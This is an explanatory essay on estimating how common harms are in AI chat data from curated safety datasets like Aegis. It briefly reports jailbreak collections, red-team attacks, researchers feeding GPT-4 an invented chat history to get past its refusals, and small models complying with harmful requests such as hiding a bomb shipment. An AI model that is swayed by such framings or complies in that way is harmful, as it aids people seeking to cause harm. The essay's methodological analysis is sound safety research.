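# Estimating how common risks are in AI conversations from annotated safety datasets, and the limits of such estimates

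## What it means to say how common a risk is

The prevalence of a risk in AI conversations is the share of conversations, messages or users that involve a particular kind of harm in a stated period. Researchers, journalists and AI companies estimate it by collecting conversations between people and chatbots, labelling the ones that look harmful, sorting them into categories such as violence or self-harm, and counting them. The result is usually a percentage, which readers tend to take to describe chatbots in general.

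In *How Safe Is AI?*, de la Torre follows a simple form of this procedure. The essay starts from about 11,000 conversations in Aegis, a dataset that annotators for Nvidia labelled for safety risks. To "quantify the real risks" of talking to AI, de la Torre merged the labels with a taxonomy of online harms and charted the shares. Anyone with the dataset can check the arithmetic behind such a chart, but it is harder to work out what the percentages describe, because the conversations in a dataset need not resemble the ones people ordinarily have.

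### Cases, populations and units

Epidemiologists have long had to be careful about the same problem. In CDC's *Glossary*, the US public-health agency defines prevalence as the number or proportion of cases in a given population. For chat data the proportion is the useful form:

prevalence = cases in the target population during the period ÷ size of the target population in that period

The target population is the full set of messages, conversations or users that the author wants the figure to describe. A case is any member of that set that meets the case definition, a list of criteria applied consistently throughout the count.

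*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such claims: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. One of its examples is the prevalence (the amount) of stereotyping (the concept) in the outputs (the instances) of a conversational search system in its current US deployment (the population). The claim "8% of AI conversations are unsafe" leaves out much of what the template requires, because it doesn't define "unsafe" or specify a chatbot, a group of users or a period.

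The population can be defined in several defensible ways. In *Position*, a paper that treats AI evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that "the outputs of a system" could mean every output it can produce, the outputs of typical use, or the outputs that people obtain by attacking it. Someone who wants to know what an ordinary user will encounter needs the outputs of typical use, while an engineer building a filter may learn more from the attacks. Either choice can give a sound figure, but only for the population it covers.

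Narrowing the denominator can greatly change the rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ask analysts to state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which countable event is the harm, and over what period. In their worked example, the denominator is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harmful event is the chatbot encouraging the behaviour or failing to discourage it. If 20 conversations in a log of 10,000 were of this kind and the chatbot responded badly in 2 of them, it would be correct to report a rate of either 10% among the conversations where a good answer matters most or 0.02% among all conversations.

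The unit of analysis, meaning the thing that gets counted, has a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in a month, who hold 10,000 conversations containing 50,000 messages. A reviewer flags 30 messages, which come from 5 users and fall in 15 conversations.

| Unit of analysis | Cases | Population | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 30 | 50,000 | 0.06% |
| Conversation | 15 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
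| User | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The last figure is more than eight times the first, though both come from the same log and the same labels. A reader cannot convert one into another without knowing how the flagged messages cluster. The 30 messages could come from as few as 5 conversations or as many as 30, so the conversation rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.3%. The message rate also depends on which messages are counted. If half of the 50,000 messages are the chatbot's replies and the reviewer read only what users wrote, the proper denominator is 25,000 and the rate doubles to 0.12%.

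The length of the time window also affects the rate, mainly when the rate counts users. Suppose all 1,000 people use the chatbot in each of four weeks, and each of the 5 writes flagged messages in only one of them. An average week then has 1.25 such users, or 0.125%, compared with 0.5% for the month. A longer window includes more people with at least one flagged exchange, even if behaviour stays the same. A weekly user rate from one company therefore can't be compared directly with a monthly user rate from another.

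The best unit depends on what the figure is for. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), which explains how the company measures rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, divides estimated views of violating content by estimated views of all content. Meta prefers views to posts because one post may reach a million people and another nobody. For fake accounts, it uses monthly active accounts instead, assuming that the damage grows with the number of fake accounts even if people never see them. A reply in a private chat usually has one reader, so counting views adds little there. A message rate helps a company estimate how much material its moderators will have to handle, while a user rate is closer to what a health service would want to know.

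A harm category's share of flagged messages is a common figure, but it is not a prevalence because its denominator excludes unflagged messages. If 12 of the 30 flagged messages contain threats, then threats make up 40% of the flagged messages but 0.024% of all messages. Similarly, CDC notes that the share of deaths due to one cause is not a mortality rate, because its denominator includes only people who died. A chart of harm categories within flagged material can show which problems labellers found most often in that material, but not how often users encounter any of them.

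### Requests, replies, potential harm and actual harm

Even when the population and unit are settled, "harmful" can refer to four things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account. The request is harmful. If the chatbot refuses, the reply is not harmful. If it gives working instructions, the reply is harmful too, and the exchange could lead to harm. Actual harm occurs when someone reads the former partner's mail. If annotators label the whole exchange "unsafe", the dataset can produce the same count in each case.

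The four also do not always come in that order. A person who asks about the safe dose of a medicine makes an innocent request, but a wrong answer could put them in hospital. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts may be in danger but has not asked for anything harmful. Counting such messages as "unsafe content" mixes people who need help with people who want to hurt others.

Content classifiers can detect toxic text but not whether a user is aiming it at the assistant or asking the assistant for it, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). The paper therefore categorises requests for sexual, violent or hateful text separately from insults and from attempts to get round the model's rules. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of real-world chatbot conversations, reports separate toxicity rates for users and models, each by turn and by conversation.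 Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the label on a reply may also depend on whether the labeller reads it alone or with the prompt that produced it. For example, a labeller can't tell whether "Yes, that's safe to mix" is harmful without seeing the question.

Potential harm is harder to label than a forbidden word or a set of instructions because it depends on who is reading. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitoring system cannot observe psychological harm directly, because such harm may build up over many exchanges and varies with the user's circumstances. For example, an affectionate sentence that may be benign once can be troubling when it recurs for weeks. They propose instead to count risk factors, which are specific things the model does, such as claiming emotions or promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. They warn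 against reading any single detection as proof that a user came to harm.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations that may leave people with distorted beliefs or with decisions that do not reflect their own values. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That position creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Transcripts seldom show whether actual harm occurred. A user who comes back and expresses regret provides some evidence of it, but the absence of such a message is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because a user may act on bad advice, regret it and never tell the chatbot.

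Organisations that track AI accidents disagree about whether to separate potential from actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". Two databases using these different definitions could record the same events but publish very different incident totals.

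The OECD describes risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Prevalence relates to probability but doesn't measure severity. A swear word and a usable recipe for a poison each count as one case, so a category can be common but trivial, or very rare but still deserve the most attention.

### From conversations to a published figure

Every estimate involves choosing conversations, labeling them, mapping the labels to harm categories and scaling the result up to a population. Each of these steps can introduce its own error.

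Choosing which conversations to include can introduce selection bias, which arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the data. The danger is greatest when the collectors were looking for problems. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that analysts who use data from red teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to estimate a risk's prevalence under typical use are likely to vastly overestimate it.

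The available data differ a good deal in this respect:

- Curated safety datasets are collections of prompts or conversations that their makers chose and labelled to train or test safety systems. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, who reviewed the open ones, found that their makers often worked in parallel and with very different goals, from reducing toxic text to assessing catastrophic risks.
- Conversation logs record exchanges that real users had with a chatbot. The public ones depend on people who agreed to share their chats or posted them.
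- Production traffic consists of the conversations a developer's released product actually handles. It comes closest to ordinary use of that product, but outsiders can rarely inspect it.
- Clinical audits look at chatbot use among known people, often patients, so researchers can compare a transcript or a report of use with what they know about the person.
- Incident records start from a reported harm and work backwards. Their totals mix together how readily people report, how widely they use the systems and how often use leads to harm, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

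Before annotators can label conversations, someone has to turn a loose idea into rules for them to apply. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A researcher first decides which groups to include, then looks for observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, and finally writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples. The annotators might be linguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers hired online. Linguists are practised at spotting the patterns and group members know how the language affects them, while crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. Meta may have two people review the same item, and brings in a third if they disagree.

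People cannot read millions of chats, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label conversations in place of a human annotator. The prompt contains much the same definitions and exceptions that a person would get. Akpinar and colleagues run the judge three times on each question and take the majority answer. They also test a cheaper arrangement in which a simple classifier screens the replies and passes only the suspicious ones to the judge. The method is spreading beyond research. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content.

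The error at this stage is misclassification, in which both people and models miss some true cases and flag some harmless ones. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a labeller avoids these two mistakes, respectively. When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases even if the false alarm rate is low.

A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of harm categories with rules for assigning content to them. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built one from dozens of earlier classifications. It has seven broad domains, including misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. They found that earlier classifications used words such as "privacy" inconsistently. An analyst who combines datasets therefore needs a crosswalk, a table that maps one taxonomy's categories onto another's. This mapping can introduce errors. For example, if one dataset files a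 request for a stalking tool under privacy and another files it under harassment, matching categories by name alone will put similar cases in different rows.

Scaling up means using a share measured in a sample to make a claim about a population. This can be a single multiplication, as when Sharma and colleagues apply the rates in their sample of Claude.ai conversations to an imagined chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day. It can also take a chain of assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all conversational AI in the United States, which requires people to behave in much the same way on every service. Scaling up can lead to extrapolation error, where a rate that is right for the conversations it came from is wrong for the ones the author applies it to.

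The margin of error published with an estimate seldom covers every source of error. Meta's 95% range for its prevalence estimates reflects sampling uncertainty, and the company lists labelling mistakes separately as a caveat. Sampling ten times as many conversations would narrow such a range, but it would not correct a biased source, a poor definition or a mismatched category.

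## Curated safety datasets and what their counts measure

Aegis, the source of de la Torre's 11,000 conversations, is a curated safety dataset. Nvidia built it to train guard models, classifiers that decide whether to block a user's message or a chatbot's reply. Training one requires examples of everything it should block, along with harmless examples it should let through.

### How Nvidia built Aegis

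For *Aegis* (2024), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia took their prompts from the harmlessness portion of a human preference dataset that Anthropic had published in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers produced the dataset by choosing between pairs of model replies in two separate jobs. For the helpfulness data, they asked a model for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to produce something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. The prompts in Aegis therefore came from people whom Anthropic paid to elicit harmful replies.

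Anthropic deliberately let the workers decide what counted as "harmful", hoping for variety. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found prompts about violent crime alongside one asking what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. They sorted the prompts into ten topics, including one labelled "irrelevant" that contained a question about whether time flows only forward.

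*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 red-team attacks that Anthropic released. About 80% of them came from roughly 50 of some 300 workers. The instructions encouraged workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance and to avoid obvious profanity. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for X that starts with Y, so the number of insults in such data depends partly on how quickly workers could type them.

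Nvidia's team kept the prompts but replaced the replies from Anthropic's model with ones generated by Mistral-7B, a small open model. Some items in Aegis are a prompt alone, while others contain one or more exchanges. In items with several exchanges, the worker had presumably written the later messages in response to Anthropic's model, so they may not fit Mistral-7B's replies.

The team collected 26,541 items, "balancing positive and negative categories". Twelve annotators in the United States, eight with a background in creative writing and four in engineering, gave each item at least three labels and agreed about 74% of the time. They could mark an unclear case "Needs Caution" rather than "Safe" or a harm category. The team based its harm taxonomy on the categories that existing moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta had in common, then added distinctions that Nvidia's customers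 would find useful. The categories therefore describe what a company might want to block, and do not come from a survey of what goes wrong in ordinary chats.

### What Aegis 2.0 changed

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, enlarged the dataset to 34,248 items and added prompts from three other collections:

- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules.
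- AART consists of red-team prompts that researchers generated with the help of AI.
- Do-Not-Answer is a set of questions that a responsible model should refuse.

The paper overstates how closely its potentially harmful prompts reflect ordinary use when it describes them as coming from "real-world interactions". Anthropic's workers wrote prompts as part of a job, and GPT-4 wrote the questions in Do-Not-Answer. DAN does contain jailbreaks that people were circulating, but those people are not typical users either.

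The team also added refusals to the dataset. Mistral-7B had complied with so many harmful requests that few of its replies were refusals, and a guard model needs to recognise those too. The team prompted Google's Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 refusals, using set strategies such as explaining the likely consequences or offering a different kind of help. The added refusals make up 30% of the 17,368 replies in Aegis 2.0, so a refusal rate calculated from the dataset would largely reflect how many the team decided to add.

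Annotators for Aegis 2.0 had judged each conversation as a whole, so the team still needed separate labels for prompts and replies. When the annotators had voted "safe", the team labeled both the prompt and the reply safe. When they had voted "unsafe", the team labeled the prompt unsafe and had three language models vote on the reply. It chose these three because their combined verdicts best matched those of WildGuard, an existing guard model, on a sample of 2,000 items. The reply labels therefore partly reflect how WildGuard classifies harm.

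Of the 29,048 items that people labelled, 15,012 (52%) had a majority label of "unsafe", 10,196 (35%) "safe" and 3,840 (13%) "needs caution". Counting the "needs caution" items as unsafe would raise the unsafe share to 65%. Nvidia's team counted them as safe when training its own models, but suggested that a company with more cautious customers might count them as unsafe.

The harmful replies in Aegis don't show what current products say to their users. They came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, responding to provocations. Ghosh and colleagues call the models that wrote such replies "unaligned", meaning that they lacked the safety training that companies now give their chatbots. Leading models with that training, the paper notes, do not easily engage with such requests. The team say they used Mistral because its licence allows commercial use, and report noticing its willingness to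 comply when they inspected the replies. But that willingness suited a project that wanted a balanced set of benign and unsafe replies. The team did not check whether the replies were coherent. When one prompt asked how to ship a bomb without getting caught, Mistral produced a rambling list of suggestions, which annotators filed under weapons and criminal planning.

NVIDIA still uses Aegis 2.0 under a new name, Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, which is listed on the page for a recent safety classifier, *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* (2026). For a guard model that covers nine languages, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, the company used a third version, which it curated synthetically. This helps with languages that have few labelled examples, but it doesn't make the data more representative of ordinary use.

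### How collection sets the shares

The effect of all these choices on a chart of harm categories can be written as a formula. Let *p* be a category's share of real use and *s* the chance that a conversation in that category enters the dataset. The category's share of the dataset, *d*, is then

*d* = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (the sum of *p* × *s* over all categories)

Each category's share of the dataset has the same denominator, so it is proportional to the category's share of real use multiplied by its chance of being collected.

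Suppose that among 100,000 conversations with a chatbot, 2,000 contain dangerous medical advice and 1,000 contain hate speech. A team building a safety dataset looks mainly for hate speech and adds some harmless conversations for contrast.

| Conversation | Number in use | Chance of collection | Number in dataset | Share of use | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 2% | 16% |
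| Hate speech | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 1% | 39% |
| Harmless | 97,000 | 0.3% | 291 | 97% | 45% |

In this example, dangerous medical advice is twice as common as hate speech in actual use, but the team is a fifth as likely to collect each instance of it. It therefore appears 0.4 times as often as hate speech in the dataset (2 × 1/5). The overall share of harmful conversations is 3% in actual use and 55% in the dataset. Every label is correct, so better annotation would not change these figures.

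A prompt entered Aegis only if a crowdworker thought of the topic and was willing to write about it, and Nvidia's team then selected the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues say that Aegis 2.0 had too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors, and that they were collecting more of both. Adding those examples will increase the two categories' share of the dataset even if users type the same things as before.

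Researchers still choose the share of unsafe prompts in curated safety datasets. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason step by step, combines unsafe prompts from a test set called S-Eval with prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations. It takes only prompts labelled safe from WildChat, so it leaves out the unsafe prompts that real users wrote in that log.

Readers can correct this distortion if they know how likely each kind of case was to be collected. Dividing the 100 medical cases by 5% recovers the original 2,000, and dividing the 250 hate-speech cases by 25% recovers the original 1,000. Pollsters similarly give more weight to groups that were less likely to answer. *TRACE* reports sampling 1% of the prompts in each combination of source, risk category and language. A reader could use that rate to recover the mix of categories in S-Eval, but S-Eval's designers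 chose that mix too.

Nobody recorded each category's chance of collection for Aegis, so the counts are compatible with any mix of harms in real use, as long as every category in the dataset occurs at least sometimes. For any set of real-use shares, we can give each category a chance of collection proportional to its share of the dataset divided by its share of use, and the formula then returns the dataset that Nvidia published. The 100 medical cases and 250 hate-speech cases above could come from real use in which the two harms are equally common, or in which hate speech is ten times as common. Treating the chart's shares as real-use shares assumes that every category had the same chance of collection, which is unlikely.

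The formula applies to samples drawn from real conversations, but prompts that people wrote for a dataset, such as crowdworkers' provocations, were never among those conversations. For such prompts, *s* can only mean how heavily the dataset represents a category relative to real use. Calculating *s* requires the category's share of real use, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

Weighting also can't correct for anything the collectors missed. Ganguli and colleagues call their own data incomplete. The models they tested were trained partly on Python code, but no worker asked for help writing an attack program. That category's count is zero, and it stays zero under any weight. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also found successful attacks that were absent from the released data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character.

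Even routine cleaning removes information about frequency. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools prompts from seven public sources and removes repeats and lightly modified attack templates, so that no single source or style of jailbreak dominates. This is sensible for a benchmark, but if ten thousand people paste the same jailbreak into a chatbot, the cleaned dataset may count it only once.

### Three earlier datasets

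Aegis is a typical curated safety dataset. Like three other well-known datasets from 2023 and 2024, it combines prompts from unusual sources with replies from models that are now old.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of replies | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Anthropic's crowdworkers, jailbreak collections, AI-generated questions | Mistral-7B, plus refusals by Gemma-2-27B | Training guard models |
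| BeaverTails | Anthropic's red-team data and one other set | Alpaca-7B | Safety training and moderation |
| WildGuardMix | Mostly AI-generated, with some from annotators and real users | Models told to comply or to refuse, and GPT-4 | Training and testing a moderation filter |
| Do-Not-Answer | GPT-4 | Six models available in 2023 | Testing whether models decline risky requests |

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, of which 55.36% are unsafe. The dataset contains only 99,734 distinct pairs, each annotated 3.34 times on average, so the percentage is a share of annotations rather than of distinct exchanges. The distinct pairs come from 16,851 prompts, because the team had Alpaca-7B answer each prompt several times and turned up its randomness to get varied replies.

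Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) included prompts from real users in *WildGuard*, taken from two public logs. They sampled 944 harmful prompts and 944 benign ones. Half of the real-user prompts in the training data are harmful only because the team took equal numbers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) included only questions that a model should not answer directly in *Do-Not-Answer*, so its harmful share is 100% by definition. GPT-4 tended to refuse to write such questions, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already begun to help. They aimed for at least ten questions for each type of risk, however often users ask about it. They accept a "potentially biased risky question distribution" in exchange for replies that are easy to grade.

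These datasets also share material. BeaverTails and Aegis both draw on Anthropic's red teaming, WildGuardMix includes prompts from Anthropic's data and from part of Aegis, and Aegis 2.0 includes Do-Not-Answer. If two of them have the same most common harm category, that may only be because the same few dozen crowdworkers wrote prompts for both. The newer *Chain of Risk* also includes BeaverTails among the seven sources it pools.

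### What curated data can support

Curated datasets are good for discovering types of harm, because one example is enough to show that a type exists. In Aegis 2.0, annotators could choose "Other" when no category fitted and describe the problem in their own words. Nvidia's team sorted these notes into nine further categories, including malware, manipulation and unauthorised advice. Ganguli and colleagues found a small cluster of attacks that sought misinformation in subtle ways and another about animal abuse. The choice of workers still affects which harms go unnoticed, as the missing attacks on code show.

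Curated datasets are also good for measuring how often a filter makes mistakes in each category. If one message in 10,000 encourages self-harm, a random sample of 5,000 messages will probably contain none, leaving an engineer no way to tell whether the filter catches them. A curated set can supply hundreds. Rao and colleagues used balanced sets of this kind to show that the open filters of 2024 did reasonably well on direct harmful requests but poorly when the same sort of request was disguised as a jailbreak, a weakness that an overall error count could have hidden.

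A safety filter's score depends on whose definitions of harm the test uses. Ghosh and colleagues compared filters by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity (the share of harmful items caught) with the share of flags that are correct. On prompts from the Aegis 2.0 test set, their own model scored 0.868 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.378. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, 0.789 to 0.770. Each filter did better on the test that followed its maker's categories. F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful, so a score from a balanced set will not carry over to traffic in which harm is rare. Sensitivity within a category carries over better if the test examples resemble what real users write.

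A third use is to compare models on identical prompts. Wang and colleagues asked six models the same 939 questions and found that LLaMA-2 was the best at not following risky instructions and ChatGLM2 the worst. Differences between prompts can't explain that gap, but a different mix of questions might produce a different ranking, particularly if one model is weak on medical advice and another on hate speech.

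Comparing models' rates of harmful replies takes more prompts than many test sets contain. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that reliably detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets of harmful prompts, has 520. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 independent prompts, one can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful replies to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. This bound is too low when many prompts are variations on one template, because they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

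Kaur shows that a clean test result sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless one also assumes some link between the test prompts and what users send. A chatbot could refuse every bomb-making question in a test and still give dangerous advice about medicines, a topic the test doesn't cover. To check how safe that assumption is, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public log. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur notes that the log represents ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what determined attackers write.

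OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on the same sets of prompts, with language models grading the replies. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% when users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The August result therefore does not show that ChatGPT was mishandling nearly three-quarters of its conversations with people in a mental health crisis.

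Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. A model's replies vary between attempts, so if engineers pick prompts on which it happened to fail, the next version will tend to look better even if little has changed. That effect is unlikely to account for a rise of 65 percentage points, so the comparison is good evidence that the October version handled these difficult cases better. Estimating how often ChatGPT failed such users in August would require a sample of their actual conversations.

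## Merging labels from different datasets under one harm taxonomy

Curated safety datasets rarely share a set of harm categories. An analyst who wants to combine Aegis with BeaverTails, or to present either one under more familiar headings, needs a crosswalk that maps one set of categories to another. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that many research groups still write their own taxonomies, although several leading developers now refer to a common one from the industry consortium MLCommons. The mapping can greatly change a category's share even if every original label is correct.

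### How analysts build a crosswalk

The simplest crosswalk is a two-column table that lists each of the source dataset's categories beside the matching target category. The analyst uses it to replace the labels and then counts again, but most of the work is deciding which categories match.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, set out unusually clear rules for merging labels. They audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, found at least ten labelling schemes that were not equivalent, and mapped them onto six harm categories. They match a label to a category only if its definition in the source paper fits the category's definition, whatever the label is called. If a label covers two categories, they record it under both and flag the split, and if it fits none, they mark it as outside the framework. They call mapping "a documented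 judgment, not a measurement", and they keep the original wording beside each match so that a reader who disagrees can redo it.

Privacy labels show why definitions matter when merging datasets. The Aegis privacy category covers any message that asks for or mentions personal details such as a phone number. The privacy subdomain in the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy, covers AI systems that leak or infer sensitive information. A message that gives a chatbot a friend's phone number therefore fits the Aegis category but not obviously the repository's.

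Some teams relabel items instead of mapping their existing labels to a new taxonomy. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test set for guard models, maps labels directly where a source's categories are compatible with its own and re-annotates the other items. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that direct mapping adds "mismatch and noise", so they relabelled all 32,460 items they took from nine datasets, including 9,219 from Aegis 2.0. Three language models judged each item separately, and the team accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the item was unsafe and on every category. The models agreed on 20,133 items (62%), and people settled the rest. Relabelling removes the need to map categories between datasets, but it takes more work and replaces the original annotators' judgments with new ones that may also be wrong.

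An analyst who uses a crosswalk can test it on items that people have labelled independently. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) wanted to sort Anthropic's 38,961 red-team attacks into the five broad categories of Do-Not-Answer. Crowdworkers had tagged only 742 of the attacks, so they used software to group the transcripts into 38 topics and then mapped the topics by hand. For example, they matched a topic with the words "drug" and "cocaine" to Anthropic's tag for making and smuggling drugs, then to a Do-Not-Answer category for illegal drugs, and finally to the broad category "Malicious Uses".

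Harandizadeh and colleagues compared the results with the crowdworkers' tags and found good agreement on three of the five categories. They dropped the other two, misinformation and harms from human-chatbot interaction (such as emotional dependence), because agreement was poor. The software had also failed to assign 11,365 transcripts to any topic. These exclusions left 24,017 of the original 38,961 attacks. Of those left, 12,397 were malicious uses, which is 52% of the remaining attacks but only 32% of the original set. Dropping uncertain cases did little damage to this study, which was about how severely models rate each kind of harm, but it could badly distort an estimate of how common each harm is.

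### Where categories fail to line up

One source category may cover several target categories. Meta's guard model Llama Guard originally had one category for "Violence and Hate", whereas Aegis separates the two. If a dataset has 1,000 items under the joint label, anywhere from none to all of them could belong under hate, and only rereading the items can narrow that range.

Ghosh and colleagues published a crosswalk of this kind with Aegis 2.0. They matched "violence" in OpenAI's moderation taxonomy to three of their own categories: violence, criminal planning, and guns and illegal weapons. When they used the crosswalk to grade a guard model, they accepted any of the three as correct. This is a sensible way to grade predictions, but it can't produce counts for the three categories because it doesn't assign each item to one of them.

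Several source categories may also merge into one. Five OpenAI categories (hate, threatening hate, harassment, violence and graphic violence) fall under Llama Guard's "Violence and Hate". An analyst can add up their counts as long as no text is counted twice. OpenAI's dataset can label the same text as both hate and threatening hate, and Ghosh and colleagues count such texts once under each label in their charts, so adding those two counts would overstate the number of texts.

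The estimated size of a very broad target category also depends on how broadly the analyst reads its definition. Slattery and colleagues' subdomain "Exposure to toxic content" gives hate speech, violence, child sexual abuse material, profanity and pornography as examples. The five Aegis categories closest to those examples make up 35% of all labels other than "Safe" in the original Aegis paper. But the definition also mentions "illegal acts", and if the analyst takes that to include the Aegis category for criminal planning, the share rises to 53%. Arguably, the subdomain covers what an AI system shows people, so a user's request for help with a burglary may belong under malicious use instead. The Aegis label alone is not enough to decide between the two.

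Some categories in a harm taxonomy have no counterpart in the datasets being merged. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three safety benchmarks with AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 specific risks in 45 mid-level categories, drawn from eight government regulatory frameworks and 16 company policies. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45 categories, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as a chatbot deciding whether someone qualifies for a loan, although regulators in the EU, the United States and China all specifically address it. SALAD-Bench lacked this category even though it combines eight public datasets.

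An analyst who mapped these benchmarks onto AIR 2024 would find no cases of automated decision-making, but only because nobody had looked for them. The frameworks behind the AI Risk Repository also leave out many categories. Slattery and colleagues found that, in an earlier version built from 65 frameworks, the average framework mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains. They report that the repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026.

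When a source category has no counterpart in the shared taxonomy, its items usually end up under "Other". In some experiments with Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues gave their guard model only the 12 core categories and relabeled nine finer risks, including malware and fraud, as "Other". This put more conversations under "Other", although the conversations themselves had not changed. The size of "Other" therefore depends heavily on which other categories the taxonomy includes.

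An item can carry several labels. Mo and colleagues found more than one category of harm in 35% of their unsafe items. Suppose that 35 of 100 flagged conversations have two labels and the rest have one, making 135 labels. A category that appears in 27 conversations then has a share of 27% if the analyst divides by conversations and 20% if the analyst divides by labels. Both are correct, but the shares of conversations add up to more than 100%.

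Keeping one label per item avoids the overlap but requires a rule for choosing which label to keep. Harandizadeh and colleagues kept the first tag a crowdworker entered. For one of their charts of Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues kept the category that most annotators chose and broke ties at random. Such rules can undercount a harm that usually accompanies a more serious one, such as profanity, which often accompanies threats.

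### Checking the 46% figure in *How Safe Is AI?*

After merging the Aegis labels with "a modern taxonomy of online harms", de la Torre reported that 46% of flagged content fell under "Other Risks", and took this as evidence of a significant gap in the categories that moderators use. Regrouping a public dataset under newer categories is common practice, and de la Torre acknowledged several limitations: one model wrote all the replies, the annotators were all based in the United States, and "Other Risks" wasn't broken down further. But the essay doesn't name the second taxonomy or show how its categories map to the Aegis labels, so the best available check is to compare the results with Nvidia's own counts.

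The original paper by Ghosh and colleagues gives these counts, from which the shares follow:

| Aegis label | Count | Share of labels other than "Safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Needs Caution | 3,461 | 21.6% |
| Criminal planning or confessions | 2,979 | 18.6% |
| Hate | 2,016 | 12.6% |
| Violence | 1,768 | 11.0% |
| Harassment | 1,241 | 7.7% |
| Sexual | 1,204 | 7.5% |
| Privacy | 1,041 | 6.5% |
| Controlled substances | 817 | 5.1% |
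| Profanity | 526 | 3.3% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 516 | 3.2% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 190 | 1.2% |
| Other | 132 | 0.8% |
| Threat | 91 | 0.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 66 | 0.4% |
| All labels other than "Safe" | 16,048 | 100% |
| Safe | 10,085 | |

The rows sum to 26,133, slightly below the 26,541 items Nvidia collected, so the table seems to give about one label per item. "Other" makes up 0.8% of the labels that are not "Safe", compared with 46% in the essay.

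De la Torre worked with about 11,000 of the 26,000 conversations, and the mix in that subset may have been different, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. De la Torre counts 9,042 conversations with one risk and 1,485 with several, or 10,527 in all. If 46% of those were "Other Risks", there would be about 4,800, but Nvidia's table lists only 132 in the full set.

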